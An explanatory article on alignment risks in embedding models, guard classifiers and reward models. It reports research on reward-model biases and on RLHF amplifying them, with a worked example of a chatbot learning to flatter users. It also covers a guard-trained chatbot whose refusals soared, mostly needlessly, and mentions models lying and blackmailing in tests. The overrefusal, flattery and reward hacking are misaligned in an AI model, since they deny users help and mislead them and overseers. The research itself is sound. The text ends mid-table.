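# Alignment risks in classifiers, embedding models and reward models

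## What are non-generative models, and what would it mean for one to be misaligned?

A non-generative model outputs a label, a score or a list of numbers, rather than new text, images or actions as a generative model does. Spam filters are an early example. Search engines use non-generative models to match queries with pages, social media companies use them to find posts that break the rules, and AI developers use them to score chatbots' answers during training. Most non-generative models used to be small networks built for one job. Many now start as large language models, the same networks that run chatbots, and differ from a chatbot only in the last step of the computation and the final stage of training.

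Three types of non-generative model matter most for chatbots. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A classifier assigns a probability to each of a few labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe". A reward model gives an answer a single score that stands in for human judgement of its quality.

### One question, three outputs

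The three types are closely related, and researchers have built all of them from one family of language models, Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. In *Qwen3 Embedding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built embedding models on Qwen3. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes classifiers that screen chatbot conversations for harmful content. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built reward models on Qwen3 and on Meta's Llama models.

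When a Qwen3 model is given the question "How do I kill a wasps' nest in my loft?", it first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers, called the backbone, then recalculates these lists one layer at a time. The smallest model has 28 layers, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models have 36. The calculation at each position uses all the tokens before it, so after the last layer, the list at the final token depends on the whole question. This list is called the hidden state, and in the smallest model it has 1,024 entries.

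A chatbot then multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and picks the next token based on those scores. A non-generative model can do without that matrix. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes making a reward model by replacing the matrix with a "head" that has a single column of weights and outputs one number. A classifier's head has one column per label. An embedding model needs no head, because its output is the hidden state itself. Heads are tiny compared with the rest of the model, called the backbone; the guard model in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) has about 2,000 weights in its head and 800 million parameters in its backbone. But training adjusts the backbone as well as the head, so three models that started out identical end up with different hidden states for the same question. They differ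 because each is trained to reduce a different number, called its loss.

For embeddings the loss is contrastive. Each training example contains a query, a document that counts as relevant to it and several that do not. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. Zhang and colleagues use a variant of a loss called InfoNCE, which in its simplest form is

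loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the query's similarity to the relevant document, each s⁻ is its similarity to an irrelevant one, and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences count. Suppose the wasp question has a similarity of 0.8 to a pest-control guide and 0.6 to an article on wasp biology, and τ is 0.1. The fraction is then 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Training changes the weights to move the guide's embedding closer to the question's and the article's further away. For the first stage of training, Zhang and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-32B, write about 150 million text pairs, so "relevant" largely means whatever Qwen3-32B paired up. The finished model can embed a whole library in advance, and documents are then ranked by how close their embeddings are to the query's. Engineers call an embedding model used this way a dense retriever.

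The standard loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. A probability of 0.9 for the correct label gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The classifier outputs a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold at which it becomes a decision. HaloGuard 2.0 computes a new score after every token of a chatbot's answer and flags the answer when one score reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. Lenin and colleagues combined the two conditions because the higher threshold catches short answers that comply at once, while the lower one catches long answers that gradually become harmful.

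A reward model scores an answer together with the question it responds to. Its training data are comparisons: two answers to the same question, with a record of which one a labeller preferred. To get from comparisons to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, sets it out as follows, with r for the score:

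P(A preferred to B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −( r(A) − r(B) ) ) )

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Say that answer A explains how to treat the nest at dusk from a safe distance, and answer B refuses because the question contains the word "kill". The reward model gives A 2.0 and B 0.5. The difference of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.82 that a labeller prefers A. If the labeller preferred A, the loss is 0.20 and the training step changes little. If the labeller preferred B, the loss is 1.70 and the training step pushes the scores towards the opposite order, about four and a half times as strongly as in the first case.

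The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would produce the same loss as scores of 2.0 and 0.5. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so training doesn't determine whether a good answer to one question should score higher than a good answer to another. A reward of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself. Liu and colleagues trained their models with this loss alone, on 26 million pairs. Human annotators and language models labelled roughly one million pairs in the first stage. In the second stage, language models and earlier reward models sorted tens of millions of pairs without further human supervision.

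### Gatekeepers and training signals

Suppose someone types the wasp question into a chatbot that can look things up. A guard model, which is a classifier that screens what goes into or comes out of a generative model, scores the question. An embedding model turns the question into a vector, and the search system fetches the documents whose vectors are nearest. The language model writes an answer from those documents while a second guard scores each token and can have the answer cut off midway. Only the language model generates text, but the three non-generative models determine whether it can start, which documents it works from and whether the user sees the whole answer.

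According to Lenin and colleagues, most commercial deployments of language models now use this arrangement, with guards checking both inputs and outputs. A model in this position is a gatekeeper, meaning that its output determines what the system lets through, shows or blocks. The wasp question is a fair test of a gatekeeper, since Lenin and colleagues found that guards flagged innocent phrases such as "kill the lights" and "shoot" in the sense of taking a photograph.

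The other role is in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the generative model being trained (the policy) writes answers to a large number of prompts. A reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Users never see these answers, and the finished product may not include the reward model, but the policy's weights still reflect how the reward model scored answers. A gatekeeper's mistake affects one request, or every request of one type, until someone replaces the gatekeeper, but replacing a faulty reward model doesn't correct a policy that has already learned from its scores.

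The same model can hold both roles. Having built a guard to screen conversations, the Qwen team also used it to train a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B, with a reward of 1 whenever the guard labelled both the chatbot's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. On a test set of mostly harmful prompts, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the share of safe answers rose from 64.7% to 100% and the share of refusals from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the team added a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, 98.1% of answers were safe with only 5.3% refusals, so most of those refusals had been unnecessary. (A separate classifier, WildGuard, did the measuring.)

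### Counting errors

A gatekeeper can fail by blocking what it should pass or passing what it should block. Lenin and colleagues tested HaloGuard 2.0 on 12,347 chatbot answers from six public benchmarks and counted 912 safe answers that it flagged. The other figures below are calculated from their published rates and rounded to the nearest ten.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
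| Unsafe answers | 4,820 | 1,170 | 5,990 |
| Safe answers | 912 | 5,450 | 6,360 |

Recall is the share of unsafe answers that the guard flagged, 4,820 of 5,990, or 80.5%. (For a dense retriever, recall is the share of relevant documents that it returns.) Precision is the share of flagged answers that were unsafe, 4,820 of 5,732, or 84.1%. The false positive rate is the share of safe answers that the guard flagged, 912 of 6,360, or 14.3%. Precision depends on the model and on the share of answers that are unsafe, which is nearly half in these benchmarks but would be far lower in everyday traffic.

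Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, and the right threshold depends on whose rules apply. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a third label, "controversial", which operators can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives results as F1, which combines precision and recall. On a moderation benchmark from OpenAI, the 4-billion-parameter version that outputs its verdicts as text scores 68.3 in strict mode and 80.7 in loose. On the Aegis benchmark, whose labels follow a stricter policy, the same model scores 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose.

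A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a 0.8 probability of being unsafe should be unsafe. A model can rank every case correctly and still be badly calibrated. Squaring a well-calibrated classifier's probabilities, for instance, would keep the cases in the same order but make the probabilities wrong. For a reward model, calibration only makes sense for pairs of answers. In the wasp example, labellers should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 82% of the time when the scores differ by 1.5.

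Every one of these measures compares the model's output with labels. None of them can detect a fault in the labels.

### Misalignment without plans

In most writing on AI safety, misalignment suggests a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with advanced models lying, hiding capabilities, sabotaging tasks and blackmailing people in simulated scenarios. A reward model or a spam filter only computes a number, so it does none of these things. Researchers have nonetheless begun to use the word for such models. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* investigates whether reward models show "emergent misalignment", an effect first studied in chatbots, where training on a narrow set of bad examples causes bad behaviour far outside that set.

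Measurement theory can provide a definition of misalignment that doesn't require a model to have plans or intentions. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) note that many things people want computers to assess, such as a teacher's effectiveness, can't be observed directly, so developers have to infer them from something observable. They argue that many of the harms discussed in the algorithmic fairness literature result directly from a mismatch between what developers want to assess and what they use to infer it. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who measures employee quality by past salary and so turns existing pay gaps between men and women, or between racial groups, into apparent differences in quality. By extension, a non-generative model is misaligned when its score departs systematically from the quantity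 it is meant to track, and other systems or people act on the score.

The best-known case comes from American health care and involves no language model. Health systems were using a commercial algorithm to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted health care costs, and unequal access to care had kept spending on Black patients down, so even an excellent prediction of costs could understate their needs. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* calls this "a misalignment between target and proxy" and argues that a conventional validity check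 would have passed the model, because cost is a reliable, well-measured quantity.

In that case the fault lay in the label, but the problem can also arise when the labels are right. Lenin and colleagues built a test of 332 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt, with only one answer turning harmful partway through. An early version of their guard flagged the harmful answer and passed the safe one in 46 pairs (13.9%). It flagged both answers in 152 pairs, neither in 134, and only the safe answer in none. The training data explains this result. Of its 144,721 unsafe answers, all but 3,122 were harmful from the first token, so the model could reach a low loss by scoring the prompt and largely ignoring the answer.

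That result also shows the difference between systematic and random error, a distinction that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) takes from measurement theory and applies to language models as judges. Random errors largely cancel over many cases, whereas systematic errors fall on the same topics or people every time. If the guard's verdicts on the two answers in each pair had been independent, with the same overall rates of flagging, it would have got about 61 of the 332 pairs backwards. It got none backwards, and its mistakes depended on the prompt.

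Whether a model is misaligned depends on its use as well as its weights, because what its score should measure can change with the use. The Qwen guard was mostly right to score refusals as safe, and there was no reason to block them when it was used as a filter. But when its score was the only reward in a training run, the score needed to measure the quality of an answer, and it did that badly.

Misuse is different from misalignment. If a government uses an accurate classifier to find dissidents, many would condemn the purpose, but the model still tracks its target. In practice, one model can raise both concerns. Qwen3Guard's list of harms includes "politically sensitive topics", which its policy defines as deliberately spreading false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. Someone may object to any guard flagging that category, which is an objection to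 what developers choose to measure. The guard would be misaligned if it also flagged true statements about a government.

The definition assumes that someone can say what the target is, which is often only partly true. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their guard, they classed 66.6% as genuine mistakes by the model, 19.4% as wrong labels in the benchmarks and 18.1% as disagreements between the benchmarks' policies and their own (some errors fell under two headings). The exact split deserves some caution because they were judging their own product by their own rules. The problem is harder for reward models, because there may be no single quantity for the score to match. A lecture that accompanies Lambert's textbook, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, points out that people's preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how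 a question is framed, and have many dimensions that training reduces to one number.

One could also object that the definition is too broad, since it covers a thermostat that reads two degrees low and overheats a house, which hardly anyone would call misaligned. The thermostat's owner can check it against a second thermometer, but a score for the quality of an answer, the relevance of a document or the harmfulness of a post can only be checked against other human or machine judgements, which have faults of their own. The term "misaligned" is most useful for scores like these, which can be wrong in a consistent direction for a long time before anyone finds a way to check them.

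### When the scorer is a language model

The line between generative and non-generative models has become hard to draw. Qwen3Guard comes in two variants on the same backbone, one with classification heads and one that writes out its verdict in words. Zhang and colleagues released a "reranker" alongside their embedding models, which re-sorts search results by having a language model assess whether a document fits the query. The relevance score comes from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, without the model needing to write either word.

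Some reward models have also become generative. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) both distinguish discriminative reward models, which have a head that outputs a number, from generative ones, which use the language model's ability to produce text. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports training both kinds. The discriminative model adds a small layer to Llama-3.3-70B. The generative one writes a critique of an answer and then a score. An attempt to build it on the same Llama model failed, and it worked only with a model that reasons before responding. Some recent guard models also reason before they label, and some accept a policy that the operator writes in plain language.

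Developers often skip the special training and instruct a general-purpose language model to compare two answers, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. In mid-2025 this worked no better than a dedicated reward model, at least on benchmarks. Liu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 70.4 across seven reward-model tests, compared with 70.9 for their smallest Qwen3-based reward model and 79.3 for the 8-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may well judge better.

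A language model used as a judge functions as a classifier or a reward model if the next system in the chain discards its critique and keeps only the verdict, such as "unsafe", "A is better" or 7 out of 10. The same definition of misalignment then applies to it. The judge's instructions often list the departures that its designers fear. For example, a widely used judging prompt that Lambert reproduces includes instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants that wrote them.

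## What do reward models prefer that nobody asked them to prefer?

A judging prompt can guard only against the departures its designers thought of. A reward model that outputs a single number has no such prompt, so a developer has to test answers to learn what raises the score. There are too many possible hundred-word answers to test them all, but *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested every one-word answer.

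### Every one-word answer

The study covered ten open reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Nine were in the top twenty in January 2025 and had between 3 and 27 billion parameters. The tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. All ten were built on a Llama 3 model from Meta or a Gemma 2 model from Google.

The researchers gave each reward model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with a single token from its vocabulary as the answer, and recorded the score. They repeated this for every token, about 128,000 for the Llama-based models and 256,000 for the Gemma-based ones, and sorted the results. Most tokens make no sense as answers, since a vocabulary also includes word fragments, emoji, bits of code and stretches of blank space. But one model's scores can be compared fairly because all the tokens answer the same question.

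Two of the ten reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and to "sonder", a word for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based one scored "freedom" highest, followed closely by "life", "imagination" and "opportunity". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based one mostly to fragments of code such as ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues see a trace of harmlessness training in the Gemma-based model's list and of helpfulness training in the Llama-based model's. But because both models were trained on the same preference data, the difference suggests an influence from the pretrained models they were built on instead.

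The wording of the question also affected the scores. The researchers used a standard list that rates each word's emotional tone from −5 to 5. When the question asked for the greatest thing, scores in eight of the ten models rose more steeply with tone among positive words than among negative ones, so those models separated good answers from very good ones better than bad from very bad. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed on average across the models, but in only five of them individually. People who label training data nearly always say which answer is better, not which is worse. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may leave reward models insensitive at the harmful end of the scale, where developers most need sensitivity.

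The models' scores for "worst" are also not the opposite of their scores for "best". Many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "sonder" again and evasions such as "depends" and "impossible".

Common words also scored higher than rare ones. For the "best thing ever" question, the effect was statistically significant in all ten models. But positive words are more common in English than negative ones, and after Christian and colleagues controlled for emotional tone, the effect remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest". For "worst", the number of models with a significant effect rose from seven to eight. They compare the effect to the mere-exposure effect in psychology, in which people come to like what they have met often. They suspect that the backbone's earlier training to predict likely words still influences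 the reward score, which should not depend on likelihood. The evidence for this is much stronger for the negative question than for the positive ones.

### Against human rankings

People might also rank love above everything, so nothing so far shows that the scores are wrong. To compare the scores with human preferences, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million comparisons among about 7,500 items. The reward models scored the same items as answers to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

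The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ averaged 0.29 between people and a reward model, which means they agreed on about 65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models, or agreement on about 78% of pairs. The reward models' rankings were thus closer to each other than to people's, but they still differed substantially. "Unconditional love" came first in five of them, "Sports bra" in one and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in another.

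Some of the largest gaps between people and the average reward model are these:

| Item | Rank by people | Average rank by reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

The low scores for groups of people also appeared in the one-word search. "Blacks" was among the lowest-scoring tokens for the small Gemma-based model, next to "killers". The small Llama-based model scored "homosexuals" below "raping".

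Christian and colleagues think this is a side effect of training for harmlessness. Hateful answers often name the group they attack, and labellers reject them. If the same words seldom appear in accepted answers, a model can lower its loss by treating the words themselves as a bad sign. Hate-speech classifiers had similarly learned to flag harmless sentences because they contained words such as "Muslim". Christian and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they did not test it against the training data, and they complain that poor documentation makes it hard to trace any behaviour to a particular choice by developers.

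A good reward model might give an ethnic group's name a low score under both questions, because it is a strange answer for the greatest thing ever and a vile one for the worst. In a separate search for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens, "Jews" appeared under both. This could explain part of the result, but not why the name of a group should score worse than a word for rape. The human rankings from EloEverything are also an imperfect comparison, because the site's visitors chose to take part, saw pictures that the reward models did not, and said what they themselves ranked higher, which isn't quite the question the models answered.

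### What the backbone brings with it

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up the contrast between "love" and "freedom". They gave the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They took the answers from psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value. "Agency" covers achieving one's own goals ("success", "capability"), and "communion" covers relationships with others ("love", "friends").

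On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative questions. The effect size, Cohen's d, was between 0.40 and 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For bell-shaped data, a value of 0.4 means that a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower group about 61% of the time. The difference is therefore modest. It is also relative, because even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

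If the lean came from the backbone, it should already be present in the language models that developers built the reward models from. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each word as the next token after the question. They found the same split in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions.

They then put the comparison in terms of reward, using a result from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer trains a base model against a reward r, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. In the ideal case the trained model gives answer y to question x with probability

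π_trained(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp( β · r(x, y) ) / Z(x)

where β sets how strongly training follows the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log [ π_trained(y | x) / π_base(y | x) ] + c(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given question, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. The algebra works even if the second model wasn't trained from the first. For example, one can treat Llama as if it had been made by training Gemma, and work out which reward would have produced it.

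The raw log-ratio exaggerates differences between tokens that neither model would ever produce. If a scrap of code has a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama, its log-ratio is 6.9. A word that goes from 10% to 50% has a log-ratio of only 1.6, although it makes a far greater difference to what users see. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which gives the scrap of code a score of almost zero and the word a score of 0.48. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and all ten ranked at the top.

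Under the hypothetical reward that turns Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" was the highest-scoring token and "Love" was the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, across models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with size. The test searched the whole shared vocabulary, and no one had selected these two words for it in advance, so the contrast is probably among the largest differences between the two families on this question.

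### How much preference data it takes

The ten public reward models differ in many ways besides their backbones. To isolate the backbone's effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and preference data, saving a copy every 1,000 steps. When they trained on about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and shrank over the first four saved copies. It stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training and had not closed by the end.

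The amount of data made more difference than its source. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second collection, the gap became small only at about 100,000 pairs. Two results suggest that this many pairs may not always be enough. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the Llama model at 106,000 pairs. The two public models from a single developer, the ones that preferred "love" and "freedom", still differed clearly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. But that developer used a method designed to preserve the backbone's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quantity.

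Preferring "freedom" to "love" is not an error in itself, but two reward models trained on the same data disagree about it, so at most one can match the people who labelled the data. Those people probably never compared the two words, and a model's preferences come from its backbone where the data don't cover them. Larger datasets reduce the backbone's influence, but it's not known by how much. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models of Liu and colleagues, which were not among the ten, were trained on about 260 times as many pairs as it took to shrink the gap between Llama and Gemma.

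### What raises the score of a whole answer

Single words reveal nothing about tone, structure or honesty. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied whole conversations with a regression. Their material was a public dataset from Anthropic with 160,800 pairs of conversations, in each of which a person had marked one as better. They had two versions of a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one from before training on this dataset and one from after. GPT-4 Turbo noted which of 19 features each conversation had. Two of the features, helpfulness and harmlessness, were targets of the training. The other 17, including eloquence and positive sentiment, they called "spoilers", because a model might learn them by accident. The regression was

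score = baseline for the prompt + sum of the imprints of the features present + error

A feature's imprint is the number of points it adds to the score when all other features stay the same. Training raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, so the reward model went from penalizing harmless text to rewarding it. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Both changes were improvements, but eloquence still added nearly two-fifths as many points as harmlessness.

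Revel and colleagues also counted how often the trained model gave the higher score to the conversation that the person had rejected. This share, which they call alignment resistance, was 26% on the model's own training data, down from 43% before training. However, in 8% of pairs the model agreed with the person before training and disagreed afterwards.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the reward model. GPT-4 Turbo, asked to judge the same pairs through its feature labels, agreed with the human labeller on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it got wrong both times. It had no preference between the two conversations in 73% of all pairs. Many of the "resisted" labels may be noise, or the two models may share a bias that the labellers did not have. The reward model is also small and old, with 435 million parameters.

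A more direct test is to change one feature and see whether the score changes. Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite about 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. Agreement with the human labels dropped from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only sentiment had a significant effect. When the preferred text became less positive, the odds of a new error rose by 13%.

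All of this depends on somebody listing the right features beforehand. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) uses a language model to propose them instead. This model, the explainer, is given a prompt and two answers, along with which answer scored higher, and suggests behaviours that might account for the difference, such as answering directly before giving context. A second language model then adds each suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as it can. A suggestion passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. The explainer is then trained on both the passing and failing suggestions, and learns to make better ones at the first attempt.

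After this training, between 38% and 48% of suggestions passed in both directions, depending on the models involved. Without the training, 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's suggestions passed. Most suggestions still failed, including many that must have sounded convincing, so there is good reason to distrust any account of a reward model's preferences that nobody has tested this way.

In one example, a chatbot was asked "Why are waves always on land?" It accepted the false premise and ended with an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. A small Skywork reward model scored the answer at −4.16. When the rewriting model replaced the final question with one asking which type of wave the user meant, the score rose to −1.69, even though the false claim remained. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference implies a 92% chance that a labeller would prefer the new version. A labeller might prefer it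 because the new question is more useful. The method finds which changes affect the score, but someone still has to decide which of these effects are faults. He and colleagues relied partly on another language model, GPT-5.5, to sort them.

Six suspect preferences emerged from 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. The model rewarded padding, polished or technical wording, repetition of the user's own details, and extra applications that the user hadn't asked about. It also rewarded a more assertive tone and, oddly, precise statements of uncertainty such as "roughly 80–90% confidence". The last two both make an answer sound authoritative.

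He and colleagues then added these habits to answers that people had rejected and trained the reward model to keep scoring those answers low. Training on this targeted data raised RM-Mistral-7B's score on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial tricks fool a reward model, from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from additional training of any kind. The targeted data had a clearer advantage on a second test, JudgeBiasBench, where it raised the score from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary data.

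Newer and stronger reward models have similar biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, four of them at or near the top of the current leaderboard. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the confident one higher. Some models that had been trained not to favor long answers instead penalized correct answers for being long.

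Fein and colleagues also tested flattery, using only questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer its highest score. After the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the models agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. For hedging, a fairly simple remedy worked: subtracting one direction from the hidden state before the head computes the score. The same operation failed for flattery because it removed the models' tendency to agree with users who were right as well as those who were mistaken.

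### From one word to a long answer

A search over one-word answers would miss some of these preferences, such as the one for confident answers. It is less clear whether the preferences it does find carry over to long answers. Reward models learn from whole answers, so a single word is an unusual input for them. They also score the text as a whole rather than adding up scores for separate words, so a word that scores badly alone might not lower the score of a paragraph that contains it.

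In the original study, Christian and colleagues used a guided search to examine longer answers. They adapted an algorithm that other researchers had built to find text that gets past a chatbot's safety training. It starts from a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps them for others that raise or lower the score. The results resembled the earlier ones. Love and joy appeared near the top, along with many emoji and remarks that the question is subjective, and scraps of code appeared at the bottom. They call this a proof of concept and say that they didn't formally test the framing effect, or the agreement with human rankings, on longer answers.

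The follow-up cites the same searches as preliminary evidence that the one-word findings generalise, but they are weak support for its main finding. The only reward model named in connection with them has a Gemma backbone, and results from one backbone can't show a difference between two backbones. The searches also look for extremes, and they turned up ungrammatical strings that a chatbot would hardly ever write.

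*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) compared how reward models score single words and full texts. Across ten reward models, words that occur only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored an average of 0.55 points higher than words that occur only in their standard American English equivalents. The models did not show this pattern when given reasoning problems in standard English and in African American English, each with the same correct answer. Algorithm problems scored higher in standard English and planning problems scored slightly higher in dialect, but all the differences were small. Elle concludes that a model's preferences for isolated words can differ from its preferences for full texts.

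That is a real warning, but the comparison is imperfect because the dialect was in the answer in the single-word test and in the question in the full-text test. Reward scores aren't comparable across questions, so a gap between two versions of a question may not reflect a preference. A policy couldn't exploit the gap anyway, since it doesn't write the questions. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) also used full texts and found a clearer result, in the opposite direction from the single-word test. Reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on African American Language than on White Mainstream English, and frequently gave African American Language lower scores. They also steered conversations towards White Mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language.

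A developer who relied on the single-word result would have gotten the direction of the dialect bias wrong. The low scores for words like "homosexuals" could be equally misleading about how reward models score paragraphs that mention gay people, or they could be accurate. Researchers could settle this with the add-and-remove method of He and colleagues, by taking ordinary long answers, changing only the group they mention or shifting their emphasis from freedom to love, and scoring them again.

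Tests on full sentences already give some evidence for the broader claim that the backbone matters. Two of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were the same size and came from the same Skywork training pipeline, but one had a Llama backbone and the other a Qwen backbone. The Llama-based model sided with a mistaken user in 31% of cases and the Qwen-based one in 24%. The researchers also attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. The confidence level that the model scored highest had a correlation with correctness of 0.35 for the Llama-based model and 0.18 for the Qwen-based one. These differences need not come from inherited values, because the two backbones also differ in what they know.

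## What happens to a model trained on a flawed reward?

Even if a reward model scores flattering answers only slightly above honest ones, a policy trained on those scores may end up flattering almost everyone, because training amplifies the preference. The amount of amplification depends largely on a penalty the developer sets.

### How training amplifies a preference

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers rarely maximise the reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to raise

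average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to question x, and π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability of giving the same answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. The constant β is the penalty for each unit of divergence.

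The policy that does best on this objective follows the formula that Christian and colleagues used to compare Gemma with Llama:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing by Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. This β is the reciprocal of Christian and colleagues' β, so a small β here means strong training. For a single question, the objective equals −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z(x). The second term is the same for every policy, and the first is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* alone maximizes the objective.

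Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. Before training, the chatbot answers honestly with probability 0.9 and flatters with probability 0.1. The reward model scores the honest answer 1 and the flattering answer 2. With β = 1, the honest answer's weight is 0.9 · e¹ = 2.45 and the flattering answer's is 0.1 · e² = 0.74, so the trained policy flatters 23% of the time. With β = 0.25, the weights are 0.9 · e⁴ = 49 and 0.1 · e⁸ = 298, so it flatters 86% of the time. With β = 0.1, it flatters 99.96% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-point difference means that labellers prefer the flattering answer in 73% of comparisons, but the other 27% of their votes hardly affect the policy when β is small.

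This example makes training look harmful from the first step because the reward model is wrong about the only choice the chatbot has, but real reward models are right about many choices. Suppose the chatbot can also give a lazy, unhelpful answer, and that its probabilities before training are 50% lazy, 49% honest and 1% flattering. In the same order, the proxy rewards are 0, 2 and 3, and the true rewards are 0, 2 and 0.

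| β | Lazy | Honest | Flattering | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 11.6% | 83.8% | 4.6% | 1.82 | 1.68 |
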